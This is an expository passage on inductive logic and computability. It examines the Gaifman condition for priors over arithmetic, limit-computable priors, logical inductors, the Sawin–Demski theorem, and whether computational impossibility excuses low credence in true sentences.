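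Hutter and colleagues proved that a prior must satisfy the Gaifman condition to learn generalisations from their instances. They consider interpretations of the language in which, roughly, every false generalisation has a counterexample with a name. A prior can become confident of every generalisation that is true in some such interpretation if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some such interpretation. They also showed that such priors exist, though their construction isn't computable.

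Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine what the Gaifman condition implies for arithmetic. They start from Putnam's demands that the language of inductive logic be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities be accessible, ideally computable. They argue that the condition follows from the ordinary rules of probability if every possible world contains exactly the things that have names. The argument also needs probabilities to add up over infinitely many mutually exclusive cases, which their other axioms don't ensure. The reasoner with the white raven obeys those other axioms, but its infinitely many zero probabilities would have to add up to 1.

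Their main theorem doesn't depend on that argument. It applies to any prior that gives probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, adds the probabilities of incompatible sentences and meets the Gaifman condition. Such a prior must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof starts with simple sentences and moves on to sentences with more and more alternations of "for every" and "there is".

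Peano arithmetic settles any statement that a finite calculation can check, such as "7 is prime", so the prior correctly gives each of these probability 1 or 0. G is the earlier claim that a certain slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Peano arithmetic proves each instance of G but not G itself, and the Gaifman condition then forces G's probability to be 1. If a generalisation of this kind is false, Peano arithmetic can prove a counterexample, so the generalisation gets probability 0.

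The next level includes claims such as "this program halts on every input", which means that for every input there is a step at which the program halts. If the claim is true, each instance is a true statement from a lower level and already has probability 1, so the claim gets probability 1. If it is false, the program runs forever on some input. The statement that it never halts on that input is a true generalisation from the level below, so that statement has probability 1 and the claim gets probability 0. The same argument works at every higher level, and every sentence of arithmetic belongs to some level.

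A reasoner with this prior is therefore certain of every truth of pure arithmetic before checking a single instance, even though the Gaifman condition was supposed to make confidence grow with the evidence.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula defined a prior that meets the condition, "has probability 1" would pick them out, so no such prior is arithmetically definable. This is much worse than being uncomputable. M's predictions are limit computable and therefore definable. A prior would still be definable if computing it required a halting oracle, or a stronger oracle that decides whether programs using a halting oracle halt, and so on for any finite number of steps.

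Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem in 1982 and addressed it by requiring definability only for simple statements about observations, such as "the fifth raven is black and the sixth is not", because the probabilities of these statements determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these statements contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the rich language no longer serves a purpose. But the restriction matters little for predicting data. An ordinary measure on infinite sequences of bits automatically meets the Gaifman condition for "every bit is 1", because it defines that probability as a limit.

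### What remains without the Gaifman condition

Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and replace truth with provability. In their weaker framework, a prior must give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

Some limit-computable priors meet these requirements. To construct one, we start with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and go through a list of all sentences, adding each sentence unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case we add its negation. The result is a complete consistent theory. The prior gives probability 1 to the sentences in this theory and 0 to all others, and a program can approximate it by revising its guesses as it finds more proofs.

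A reasoner with this prior is certain about everything, so evidence can't change its mind. To fix that, Mercier and colleagues add symbols for observations, build several theories from different observations, and average the theories. For instance, half the weight could go to a theory in which the first raven is black and half to one in which it is white. Seeing the raven then rules out one theory.

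This lets the reasoner learn about ravens, but beliefs about arithmetic can still be arbitrary. If the denial of G comes first on the list, the theory includes it, because Peano arithmetic doesn't refute it. If every theory in the average uses the same list and none of the starting observations bears on G, the reasoner is certain that G is false merely because of the order of the list.

Mercier and colleagues are also dissatisfied because at no stage of the computation can anyone tell how far off the current estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. They write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Scientists also rely on methods that are correct only in the limit of infinite data, but sensible scientists check how fast those methods converge, and here there is no rate to check. The conditional probabilities a reasoner would use are also limit computable, so they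 have the same problem.

One can't do better within this framework, because no program can approximate such a prior from below, though one can approximate M that way. If one could, a program could also take the sentences in order and, for each one, search for an answer, true or false, that has positive probability together with all the answers so far. At least one answer always does, and an estimate above 0 eventually confirms it. The program would then print a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Levin's way round Putnam's argument doesn't help, because it lets the probabilities of two continuations add up to less than the probability of the sequence they continue, whereas the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1.

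Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a computable prior that builds in fewer logical truths but yields a conclusion once it has been updated on the premises. Logical inductors already use a related strategy, with prices that are computable each day but obey the rules of probability only in the limit. However, the limiting prices are one of these limit-computable priors, so they also lack a usable rate of convergence.

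### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Even the most attractive part of the Gaifman condition, confidence in true generalisations whose instances a computer can check, has a drawback. Will Sawin and Abram Demski found it at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that if a computable sequence of beliefs is coherent in some plausible ways and converges to certainty about every true generalisation of this kind, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true sentences of the next, more complex form, "for every x there is a y such that…".

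Claims that a program halts on every input show why. If a program p runs forever on input 5, then "p never halts on input 5" is a true generalisation, because p is still running at every step. Its probability therefore tends to 1, so the probability of "p halts on every input" must tend to 0.

Now suppose that whenever a program does halt on every input, the sentence saying so has a limiting probability of at least 1%. One could then guess each day whether a given program halts on every input, answering "yes" if the sentence's current probability is above half a percent and "no" otherwise. For every program, these guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. But computability theory shows that no program can do this, even if it may revise each guess any finite number of times. So some true sentence of this form must have a limiting probability below 1%, and the same argument works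 for one in a million or any other positive threshold.

The situation is worse if the limiting beliefs must be coherent, meaning that they obey all the rules of probability. *Logical Induction* notes that no computable method can meet this requirement and also become certain of every true generalisation of the simpler form. Logical inductors have coherent limiting beliefs but lack that certainty, which is why the price of G never converges to $1.

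### Mistaken rules, unattainable ideals and defects

Nicod's criterion is a mistaken intuition. In Good's example, a reasoner who raised its confidence that all crows are black would be misreading the evidence. This doesn't depend on computing power, since anyone can do the sum by hand.

The Gaifman condition for arithmetic is better described as an unattainable ideal, though this depends on what the reasoner means by "number". The axioms of Peano arithmetic also allow interpretations with numbers beyond the ordinary ones, so a reasoner who knows only the axioms isn't justified in being certain of G. But most people who ask whether a program works on every input mean the ordinary inputs. For them, there is nothing wrong with believing every truth about those inputs and no falsehoods, but no computable method can achieve this.

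A fault in a prior is a real defect if the reasoner could have avoided it without losing the guarantee. The universal prior that predicts a 0 after a thousand 1s has such a defect, because the sensible prior it was built from dominates the same rivals and is no harder to approximate. The dogmatic prior that stops an agent from trying a better lever is defective in the same way.

Under M, belief that all ravens are black falls slightly, infinitely many times, during an endless run of black ravens. It is less clear whether a rational believer must avoid these falls. Rescaling M leaves only finitely many of them but makes the prior harder to approximate. The falls shrink to zero and the belief still tends to 1, so a reasoner could reasonably accept them rather than rescale.

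Some doubt about G is unavoidable, but a logical inductor that settles at 1% for G also has a defect. Another logical inductor settles at 99%, so the theorem that rules out certainty doesn't explain why this one assigns such a low probability.

### Whether impossibility excuses a belief

The argument for excusing a belief that no computable prior avoids is that rationality can't require the impossible. A person who reasons carelessly could have done better, but no amount of care would let anyone compute an uncomputable prior. On this view, someone called irrational for holding such a belief has nothing to correct.

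Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, places a standard based on computability between two positions. Jennifer Carr defends ideal epistemology, which asks what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe. David Thorstad defends bounded rationality, which judges thinkers by what is feasible for them. The computability standard allows any amount of time and memory but demands only what some program could do. It would therefore excuse uncertainty about G, but not a mistake that a longer calculation would have corrected.

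Defenders of ideal epistemology can accept that nobody meets the ideal and still deny that this makes the resulting beliefs rational. Whether a belief fits the evidence is a separate question from whether the person who holds it is to blame. A reasoner who assigns a true sentence a probability of one in a million may be blameless, but anyone who bets according to that probability will still lose money.

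Impossibility theorems can also be narrower than they look. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a fault in computable Bayesian priors over logic. Someone who tells the reasoner only true, provable statements, but chooses their order, can push its beliefs up and down as far and as often as they like. The fault remained when the reasoner updated on the fact that a sentence was provable instead of on the sentence itself. Every computable reasoner seemed bound to have this fault until Sam Eisenstat found a way around it. Anyone who had excused the fault as unavoidable would have had no reason to look for a solution.

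Even a theorem that covers every computable method usually shows only that each method must go wrong somewhere. Sawin and Demski's theorem doesn't identify which true sentences must have low probabilities. Similarly, in Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but another computable predictor gets that sequence right. For any finite list of sentences that the axioms leave open, some logical inductor's limiting prices are all close to the truth. Impossibility alone is therefore never an excuse for giving a particular true sentence a low price.

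The defender can reply that such an inductor exists but nobody knows how to identify it without already knowing the answers. This reply works well when the reasoner has no evidence about the sentence. It is weak for G, because every instance checked so far has been true, and it does not defend a reasoner who expects a 0 after seeing a thousand 1s.
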